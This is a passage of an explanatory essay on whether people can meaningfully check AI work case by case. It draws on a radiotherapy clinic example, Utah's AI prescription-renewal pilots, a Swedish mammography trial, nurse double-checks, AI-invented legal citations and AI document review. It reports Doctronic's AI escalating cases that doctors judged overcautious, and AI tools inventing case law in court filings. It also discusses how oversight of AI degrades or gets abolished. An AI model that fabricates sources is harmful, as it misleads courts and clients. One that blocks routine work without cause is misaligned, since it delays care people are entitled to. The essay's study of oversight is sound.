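A clinic could borrow the method by having a colleague pick a signed plan at random and ask the specialist why the edge of the tumour lies where it does, or which organ limits the dose. Any plan can be used for this, while testing whether she catches errors requires a plan that contains one. If she had skimmed a quarter of her plans, 17 of these conversations a year would almost certainly reveal it. They would not show how many errors she misses when she reads carefully, because she could explain a plan fluently even if she shared the AI's misreading of the scan. The method is also untested, and Bodkin and colleagues name the lack of real-world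 experience as a main limitation.

### Does review work only for narrow tools?

Relins and Birks argue that an organisation cannot both save labour with a general-purpose AI system and oversee it meaningfully. If they are right, this limits what any of these measures can achieve. A narrow AI tool, built for a single task, produces something like a risk score with a known error rate. The person using it does not check the calculation, but adds context that the tool lacks and decides what to do. A general-purpose system built on a large language model does the analysis itself. To find a mistake in that analysis, a reviewer must either already know the right answer, which makes the system unnecessary, or work it out, which repeats the work the system was supposed to save.

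The argument is strongest when most of the work is reading. Suppose an AI system summarises a 400-page case file. An officer can quickly check that each quotation is accurate, but he has to read the file to find out whether the summary left out a crucial witness.

The clinic's specialist, by contrast, can review a plan in a third of the time she needs to write one, because much of the writing is drawing outlines and adjusting doses, and she can check these faster than she can do them. She can also reject a draft for one serious fault without working out a complete alternative. If careful review did take as long as writing the plan, Relins and Birks's argument would refute the claim that AI saves time, but the AI could still improve care by providing a second opinion.

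A narrow tool does not guarantee good review either. In the mammogram and heart-sound experiments, the AI gave a simple rating or classification, and the readers still deferred to it. They were judging the same image or recording as the AI, so they had no extra context to add. Good review seems to depend on whether the reviewer has evidence or knowledge that the system did not use, and can check the output against it with reasonable effort.

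Relins and Birks would not accept narrow deployment as a remedy. They consider a tool built on a general-purpose model to be general-purpose however narrowly it is packaged, because it keeps the model's biases and fluent rationalisations. They are right that narrow use doesn't remove these, but some of what they value in narrow tools depends on the task as well as the model. A treatment plan has a stated dose, a target and limits for each organ, so specialists can largely agree on what is wrong and count the errors. They could not do that for everything a police force might ask a chatbot. A clinic loses this advantage if it gradually starts using its system to write letters, triage referrals and summarise case histories, even if the model stays the same.

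### Will operators keep the cap?

The commercial objection is that a limit on volume will last only until the AI looks reliable, because each plan above the limit brings in revenue or shortens a queue, while the harm it might do is rare and uncertain. Muney told ProPublica that Cigna's system had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

This has already happened with Claude Code's permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for most individual and team plans, with software screening the agent's actions. Anthropic reported that the new mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. The decision looks sound, since the software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly let through. But it also shows how an operator could let review deteriorate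 by asking for it too often, then cite the poor results as a reason to abolish it, without finding out what a reviewer with fewer cases would have caught.

Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to put similar pressure on comprehension audits. They think the strongest protection would be an outside mandate that binds all the competing companies. A clinic's regulator or insurer could make the cap a condition of using the system, and require a measured catch rate before anyone raises the cap.

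The number of errors reviewers find is the wrong basis for that decision because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, an institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch. If the specialist's catch rate fell from 60% to 20% while the AI stayed the same, she would find about one wrong plan a year instead of three or four, and the AI would appear three times as reliable. A clinic that raised the cap in response would be sending her more plans because she was catching fewer of the bad ones.

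## What has medicine learned from checking AI case by case?

In Utah, a state office already decides when a company may relax expert review of its AI system. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that needed an exemption because the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents Doctronic as the first AI to prescribe routine refills legally. Doctors approve every renewal at first. If the results are good, they check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually only a sample.

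### How the Utah pilot works

*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a system in which a patient pays $4 and chooses from about 190 medicines. Most are long-term treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

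The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves her identity and photographs the old label or the bottle. Software matches her name and the medicine, then searches a national prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule. The AI asks whether the medicine is working and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, a doctor takes over. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

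Press reports disagree about how long the doctors keep checking. Under the original agreement, a doctor reviewed every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI would send renewals directly and doctors would review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state has since changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to the second phase, so reports of 250 in total are out of date. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement allows sampling only in the third phase, and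 the state's list of contract changes does not alter that.

Only the first phase is case-by-case review. In the second, a doctor still looks at every renewal, but the patient may already be taking the medicine by then. A phone call the next day would usually be soon enough to correct a mistaken renewal of an allergy tablet, but it could be too late for a blood thinner.

### The first five months

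In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. The first or second doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommendations.

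The 91% is the more informative figure. The second doctor saw only recommendations that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The second doctor accepted about six of every nine. The first doctor may have been too cautious in those six, or the second too lenient. To find out, the company would also have to send second doctors some of the renewals that the first had approved.

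Both figures come from Doctronic's own doctors and a small sample. The state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the AI's ordinary judgments, but the doctors and the AI could all be missing the same rare, dangerous requests.

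Doctors judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so it was hard for them to notice what was missing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record might contain and a dispensing record does not: recent kidney tests, blood-pressure readings, a new diagnosis, or a discharge letter showing that a hospital had stopped the drug. If a patient forgets to mention that her hospital changed her treatment last month, the AI may recommend the old medicine and the doctor may approve it. The clinic's specialist can catch a similar mistake because she has the scans and notes, but Doctronic's reviewers have much less to check the recommendation against.

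Doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations overcautious, which amounts to nearly 9% of all requests. These are the pilot's false rejections, and they do fairly little harm because the patient still reaches a doctor. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help patients who now wait needlessly, but the earlier reviews would no longer describe the system in use.

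There was little evidence of harm or benefit. In a status note after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst in cases where doctors and the AI disagreed. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients were better off, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

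### What 250 clean reviews would show

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the state can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 reviews are too few to show it. At 1.2%, 10,000 unreviewed renewals would include 120 serious errors. Another 1,000 clean reviews would lower the limit to 0.24%, or 24 errors in 10,000 renewals.

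Those limits assume that the doctors notice every error. If they catch 60%, as the clinic's specialist does, 250 clean reviews show only that the error rate is below about 2%. If they catch a third, like the doctors who checked AI-drafted messages to patients, the limit is about 3.6%. More reviews don't help with errors that the reviewers cannot see, such as a cancelled prescription that still appears active in the database.

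Requiring 250 reviews per group makes the test much stronger, because the old rule let the 250 be any mixture of medicines. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, doctors would have seen ten of them, and ten reviews without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. Doctors must now review 250 requests in that group, although a group's average can still hide one dangerous drug among many safe ones.

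The new rule also makes the first phase much longer. Nonalgorithmic cites data from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER showing 2,317 requests between January and September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. (The AI's 72% recommendation rate probably leaves out requests that failed earlier, for example because the system could not match the patient to the prescription.) If only completed renewals count, at most two groups could have reached 250 by September. Rarely requested medicines may stay under full review for the whole pilot, which is sensible because the state will have learned least about them.

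Utah's other AI pilots set a minimum rate of agreement between doctors and the AI. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines, must exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and reach 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Nolla Health, which treats acne, needs at least 95%. Doctronic would fail both tests with its 91% agreement based on the first doctor's verdict, but would pass Nolla's with 97% if a second doctor's approval also counted. A regulator that sets such a threshold therefore has to define agreement before the results come in.

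Any such threshold also rewards a company when its reviewers agree with its system. Doctronic's agreement sets benchmarks for approval, agreement and escalation rates, but none for how many planted errors its doctors catch. If the state slipped some unsuitable requests into the queue, it could test the doctors as well as the AI.

### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter on 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it was running. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgment, they wrote, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

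The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill, so the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. They also said medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and they invited the board to review the data. This answered the board's concern about patients in April better than its concern about where the pilot was heading, because the first phase was meant to test whether the doctor's review could stop.

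The state made a stronger argument in its May memorandum by comparing Doctronic with what patients otherwise get. In ordinary primary care, a clinician covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Most states let pharmacists give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. About a fifth of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, by one estimate the state cites. Patients who run out of medicine can come to harm too. Before Doctronic, many patients were not getting a full review by a doctor with complete records, though such a review may be better than the AI's.

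The same memorandum concedes that missing records matter most in long-term treatment. An emergency doctor without a patient's records can at least examine the patient. The office decided against requiring full records for every renewal. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note their reasons if they decline. It proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. For blood thinners, for example, the AI would ask about bleeding before every refill, and after about 90 days the patient would see a doctor, with current laboratory results.

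The dispute then eased somewhat. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in May the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter and to meet with the AI office about regulating such pilots. The two bodies have since set up a working group. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that AI should complement doctors' judgment, not replace it. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic order, but the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

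Doctronic has a commercial reason to want that. If a doctor earns $150 an hour, a $4 fee pays for 96 seconds of her time, before any other costs. The company can afford full review during a pilot, but could hardly afford it permanently at that price.

By late November, the state had tightened the threshold and removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. Its FAQ listed no group as having moved to the second phase. The agreement's first twelve months had ended in October, and the law allows the office to grant extensions. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available. Utah has approved more AI pilots, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

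### Breast screening with fewer human readings

The strongest evidence for reducing human review comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard screening or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk images the software also marked suspicious areas.

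In the interim results, radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms.

Those percentages count a cancer as missed if it was found between screening rounds. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and 82 found between rounds, while the other group had 262 and 93. Most of the improvement came from finding 76 more cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women who had them. Cancers found between rounds are a more direct sign of what the readers missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that reducing human reading did not harm patients than that the AI saved lives.

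One radiologist with software might do as well as two without it because two radiologists with similar training tend to miss the same cancers, while software may miss different ones. The risk score also directed the second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, which may also have helped. The trial introduced the software's reading and this targeting together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

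Laboratory studies had suggested that radiologists might overlook cancers the software did not flag. That may have happened in Sweden too, but the gains were larger than any such losses.

A radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial supports replacing most second readings with software, but it did not test replacing the first. The clinic's equivalent would be buying an automated checker instead of hiring a second specialist to re-read every plan.

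Breast screening was also unusually well suited to such a test because screening programmes handle huge numbers of similar images, and a missed cancer often becomes apparent within two years. The trial compared the two methods on more than 700 cancers. The clinic has only six wrong plans a year, so it would need evidence from a much larger group of hospitals before dropping its specialist's review on the basis of a similar result.

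### Approving a consultation the AI has held

In screening, the radiologist and the software look at the same image, but when an AI interviews a patient, it determines much of the evidence the doctor will see.

Google has tested case-by-case review with guardrailed AMIE, a version of its medical AI that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. It then writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a treatment plan for a doctor, who can edit them before anything goes to the patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested the system on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and a separate group of doctors did the same job under the same restrictions, and supervising doctors reviewed both the AI's work and theirs.

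AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either human group, and the final decisions were also better after a supervising doctor had reviewed them. Supervising AMIE took less of a doctor's time than a full consultation had taken in earlier research.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates clinicians, who are not normally banned from giving advice when they interview patients. The comparison also does not show how much the supervising doctors contributed. If AMIE's drafts were better to begin with, the final decisions would have been better even if the doctors had caught few errors. To measure the value of the review, researchers would have to compare the drafts with the approved versions and count the serious errors the doctors removed and any they introduced.

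Utah is now trying a narrow version of this with real patients. Nolla's AI assesses adults with mild to moderate acne and can recommend only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. In the first stage, according to the state's FAQ, two Utah-licensed doctors must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. After hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement, and none in which the AI ignored a rule requiring it to stop, the company may apply to have doctors review prescriptions weekly instead. Later, they would audit at least 10% each month. A serious adverse event would return the service to full review.

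The strictest review in the Utah programme therefore applies to one of its least dangerous treatments. This makes sense for an experiment, because diagnosing a patient and starting treatment are harder than renewing a prescription, and acne is a safe condition for testing how well an AI does the harder tasks. It would make less sense as a permanent arrangement, because two doctors' time is a lot to use on preventing a poor choice of cream. The promise to return to full review is still worth keeping, but it can be met only if enough doctors who still know how to do the work are available at short notice.

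### Two nurses checking one dose

Requiring two approvals helps most when the second person judges the case afresh. Hospitals have long seen what happens when that person doesn't, because many require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of them, but the check was independent for only 36 doses, or 1%. In nearly all the other completed checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated. Among the doses that required a double check, the researchers found no significant difference in errors between those that received one and those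 that did not.

Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it. A specific doubt may have led them to check more carefully, or the nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful anyway. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations. It does show that a hospital can have excellent compliance with a double-checking rule even when almost none of the checks are independent.

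A second nurse can help under better conditions. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) describes a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses cared for a simulated patient and faced two planted mistakes. With a single check, 54% noticed that the vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 100% with a double check. Only 9% noticed a wrong dose calculated from the patient's weight with a single check, and 33% with a double check. These figures are rough because so few pairs took part. A nurse can spot the wrong drug by reading the vial's label but has to redo the calculation to find the wrong dose, and most missed it even with a double check. A program with the correct weight could do that calculation every time.

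There is little evidence that double checks protect patients. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) found 13 studies, none of which measured whether the practice reduced harm. Many hospitals have therefore had nurses spend time on double checks for decades without establishing that they help. An AI review in which someone reads the system's answer and agrees with it could easily take up staff time in the same way, with no established benefit.

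The lesson for Nolla's pilot is that neither doctor should see the other's decision before recording her own. Even then, both would read the same AI-written assessment first, so both could make an error that neither would have made without it. One doctor who looks at the patient's skin before reading the assessment might be a better check than two who read it first.

### Which clinical tasks favour full review

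The value of a doctor's review can vary widely within a single service, depending on the medicine, as Doctronic's list shows. Suppose, with invented figures, that one renewal in 200 is wrong, a doctor catches 60% of wrong renewals, and her review costs $10. Ignoring false rejections, the review pays for itself only if a wrong renewal does more than about $3,300 of harm. Renewing an allergy tablet by mistake will seldom do that much harm. A blood thinner that causes bleeding in the brain can do far more, so for that drug the doctor's review could be worth keeping permanently, provided she can see recent kidney results and knows about any planned surgery.

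Without that information, paying her to approve every renewal would add little protection. Better evidence should come first. Utah's proposal for blood thinners provides it by having the patient see a doctor with current laboratory results, instead of having a doctor reread the chatbot conversation.

Full review is more clearly worthwhile for radiation treatment, major surgery and chemotherapy, where a wrong plan can do lasting damage in one step. Each specialist also handles few enough of these treatments for careful review, and the reviewer usually has scans, biopsy results or the patient herself to compare with the AI's proposal. The Utah office reasons similarly when deciding what to test at all. It is less willing to allow a trial the worse and less reversible the harm from a wrong answer would be.

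Mammography shows that a risk of serious harm does not always require two human reviewers. A missed cancer can kill, but screening programmes can measure how often cancers are missed across thousands of women and use that data to decide how many readers they need. For a rare cancer with an unusual treatment plan, no hospital will have such data for years, if ever. A specialist's review is most valuable in these cases because nobody knows how often the AI is wrong, and she may be the only person who can recognise its mistakes.

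Urgent treatment needs a different arrangement. If a patient is having a stroke, the AI's reading of the scan cannot wait in a queue for a doctor to review it. The doctor can treat the patient while using the AI as a second opinion, or the AI can alert a specialist sooner. In both cases a doctor still sees every patient, but care can begin without a doctor first approving the AI's output.

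## What do court filings and document review show about checking AI by hand?

Court filings seem ideal for case-by-case review. A law firm files few of them, a lawyer signs and answers for each one, and anyone with access to the published decisions can check what it says about the law. Lawyers also use AI for document review, in which a party to a lawsuit sorts thousands or even millions of files to find those it must hand over to the other side. That is too many for people to review each file as carefully as they should review a brief.

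### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring practice, apologised to the judge for errors in it. The motion contained invented cases and misquoted authorities, some of them AI "hallucinations", and the firm had to make dozens of corrections across several documents (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*).

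Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and tracked who had done so. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check all AI-generated citations independently before sending anything to a court. The lawyers on this motion did not follow the policy, and the firm's separate review of citations missed the errors too.

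Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented parties opposing the motion, found them. Dietderich telephoned the firm to thank it.

### Why an opponent may check better than a colleague

Earlier the same year, Boies Schiller and a second firm, Just Food Law, were representing customers in a proposed class action against Amazon. A Just Food Law attorney used generative AI on a filing, and Boies Schiller failed to catch the invented material, according to Law360. These two incidents prove little, especially as different lawyers may have been involved, but there are good reasons to expect a firm to catch an opponent's false citations more often than its co-counsel's.

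An opposing lawyer gains by finding a fault in a filing. If she shows that a case cited against her client doesn't exist, the other side's argument loses its support and the judge stops trusting the lawyers who made it. When a colleague of the author finds the same fault in an emergency motion, the main effect is to delay the filing. The opponent also has to look up the cited cases to answer them, so she will discover a fake one, while a colleague can approve a well-written paragraph without opening any of the cases. The colleague may also assume that the author has checked the citations, much as the second nurse in a double check may rely on the first. Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate depends on similar incentives, because each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims.

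Lawyers caught using bad citations do not always become more careful. In a New York case, Ader v. Ader, the plaintiff reported that some of the defendants' citations were fake or did not support the argument, and asked the court to punish the defendants' lawyers. The lawyers' reply contained even more invented citations, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rulings on AI.

Relying on opposing lawyers to catch errors is a poor substitute for checking a document before it goes to court. The Prince motion's false citations went uncorrected for nine days. Some requests reach a judge before the other side has had a chance to respond, and some opponents have no lawyer. When opposing lawyers do catch errors, their clients pay for checking that the document's author should have done. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) cite several American decisions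 in which courts considered opposing lawyers and judges badly placed to do this checking. An opposing lawyer also won't point out a mistake that helps her own client, such as a concession that an AI-drafted brief should not have made.

The clinic has no opposing side to look for faults in a treatment plan, and those faults need to be found before treatment starts. It could ask a second specialist to argue against the plan and give her credit for each real fault she finds. She would probably raise more false alarms than an ordinary reviewer, so someone else would have to decide which objections were sound, as a judge does in court.

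### What the count of court cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

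The database can't be used to work out how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Those 800 would be fewer than one in a thousand if lawyers had filed a million AI-assisted documents, but one in 25 if they had filed 20,000. The count also leaves out false citations that no court noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing, so it is weak evidence of how well lawyers check. The cases without lawyers provide no evidence about expert review, because no expert reviewed those filings.

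Trends in the count are also hard to interpret. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, notes that the database grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, but Charlotin had only started collecting cases when that year began. The numbers have since fallen. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. A fall in fake cases also wouldn't show whether subtler errors, which judges and opponents are less likely to notice, had become more or less common.

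### Which mistakes software can catch

Even a low error rate per citation can make a brief unsafe. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from early models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a model from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing a false one at the lower rate, and a 74% chance at the higher rate. Newer models may do better, as Charlotin's figures suggest, but a lawyer still has to check that every citation is real.

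Software is good at checking that cited cases exist. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free tool that matches citations against more than 18 million in its database, CourtListener. Hicks explains that the tool can show that a case exists and where to read it, but not whether the case supports the argument.

AI agents can attempt the second check as well. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added statements about cases that older AI models had written, many of them wrong. They then measured how many errors two agents found:

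| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not say what the brief claims | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The agents did poorly on page numbers because free databases often lack the official ones. Their results on misrepresented cases were better than most of the experts' results in the medical experiments, although no lawyers took this test for comparison. The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten mistakes that people had left in briefs filed before 2022. Agents like these would therefore help a firm that relies only on people to check citations.

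However, the agents also flagged many passages that were correct. Only 40.8% of the passages that the GPT-5 agent flagged were wrong, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. About half of the brief excerpts contained planted errors, so in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false. Some flags were false because the agent mistook a gap in the database for a fake case. Of 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, the GPT-5 agent flagged a quarter and a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent flagged two thirds. A lawyer can usually resolve such a flag quickly with a paid database, but a person without a lawyer may not have access to a paid database.

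The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, and many of the planted errors simply changed what a case had decided. Real misuse of a case can be harder to define. Lawyers often argue that a decision about one situation should also apply to another. Whether the decision "supports" the argument then depends on whether the comparison is fair, which someone has to judge by reading the case.

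Other mistakes do not appear in the citations. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Commercial databases track decisions that are no longer good law, but a lawyer has to know the client and the case to notice a harmful concession. She therefore makes the best use of her time by letting software confirm that the cases exist, then reading them herself and considering what the brief should have argued.

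### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

Many lawyers use research tools that retrieve legal documents and have a language model answer from them, but these tools also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that put the error rates of leading products at 17% to 33%. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested eight experimental systems on questions about European data-protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%, and the share with at least one contradicted claim ranged from 5.3% to 27.9%. None of the systems used a model newer than GPT-5, so current products may do better.

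Those figures also show why checking takes so long. On data-protection questions, one of the better systems made about 18 claims per answer. On average only 1.5% of them lacked support, but one answer in five contained at least one unsupported claim, and a lawyer has to check every claim in an answer to find it.

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible because they must verify its output by hand. Lawyers have duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, so the more they use AI, the more output they must check.

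*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, replies that lawyers have always had to verify work, including memos from juniors and drafts from partners, and that editing an AI's first draft is faster than starting from nothing. It adds that people make mistakes too, that many litigators never read all the cases they cite, and that general chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, while specialised tools are improving quickly. It faults Yuvaraj for offering no measurements of lawyers' time, but gives no figures of its own.

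A lawyer with more than three decades in practice defended Yuvaraj in the comments. He wrote that textbooks and case indexes lead a researcher to real cases, while someone searching for an invented case will never find it and may need a long time to be sure it doesn't exist. Lookup tools have since made that search much quicker for many citations. His other objection, that a lawyer must also check for what the AI left out, is harder to answer. An answer can cite five real cases accurately and omit the one that defeats the client's argument, just as the summary of a case file can leave out a crucial witness.

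Whether AI saves time therefore depends on the task and on what the lawyer would have done without it. Suppose checking each of 18 claims takes three minutes, or 54 minutes in all. She saves about an hour if the research would have taken two hours without AI, but loses time if it would have taken 45 minutes. If she would have read the same cases anyway, though, most of the checking isn't extra work. If she used to cite cases without reading them, checking does add time, but she should have been spending that time already.

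The paradox is most convincing for legal research, where checking an answer properly can mean repeating the work, and weaker for drafting from cases the lawyer already knows. In both, skipping the checks can make AI look more valuable than it is. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers did not really save time by leaving their citations unverified, because they later had to review every filing in the case again.

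### Sorting thousands of documents

In document review, lawyers call a document responsive if the other side is entitled to see it. Recall is the share of responsive documents that the review finds, so it corresponds to a catch rate. Precision is the share of selected documents that are responsive. If there are 100 responsive documents and a review selects 120, of which 80 are responsive, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. A review that selected everything would have perfect recall but would give the other side a large number of irrelevant files.

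Lawyers once assumed that the most reliable way to review documents was to have people read every one. In an influential 2011 paper, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack argued that review could be more effective and more efficient with software that learns from documents people have labeled which others are likely to be responsive. The paper drew on 2009 tests with 569,034 emails, of which at most 1.5% were responsive to any one request. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that results ranged from 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision to 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision.

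An American court endorsed software-assisted review in 2012, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). PLC Magazine (2026) notes that parties in England's business and property courts must now consider it when they have more than 50,000 documents. Language models are newer to the task, and Winston & Strawn knew of no ruling that had declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are responsive.

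In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as responsive only if it showed that someone had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One review used a language model with instructions that a lawyer wrote, and the other used older machine learning with a team of 24 people. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review, and found 73 responsive.

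Measured against the expert, the language model had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, while the team had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that using the model took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team took 1,123 hours. The team therefore spent about two minutes or less on each document, far less than the clinic's specialist spends on a plan.

Cormack and Grossman object that the comparison was unfair. The team's process selected a document only if both the software and a junior lawyer marked it responsive, while the language model's choices needed no human approval. When the same junior lawyers' judgments were used to filter the language model's choices too, its recall fell from 88% to 59.5%. Without that filter, the older software's recall reached 97.2%, but that would have required so much human labelling that few courts would consider the cost reasonable.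 Another older method, trained on only 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, did about as well as the language model, and its decisions matched the expert's slightly better than the junior lawyers' did. Cormack and Grossman developed that method, so they have a stake in the result, but their main point follows from the study's own data.

In this review, requiring human approval of every selected document made the results much worse. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no software could have achieved high recall when they made the final decision. They also accepted many documents that the expert would have rejected. Some of these differences were honest disagreements about a difficult legal test. Professional reviewers in other studies disagreed just as much, and an archivist who judged the same records twice did not always agree with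 himself.

### A quality check that reported 100%

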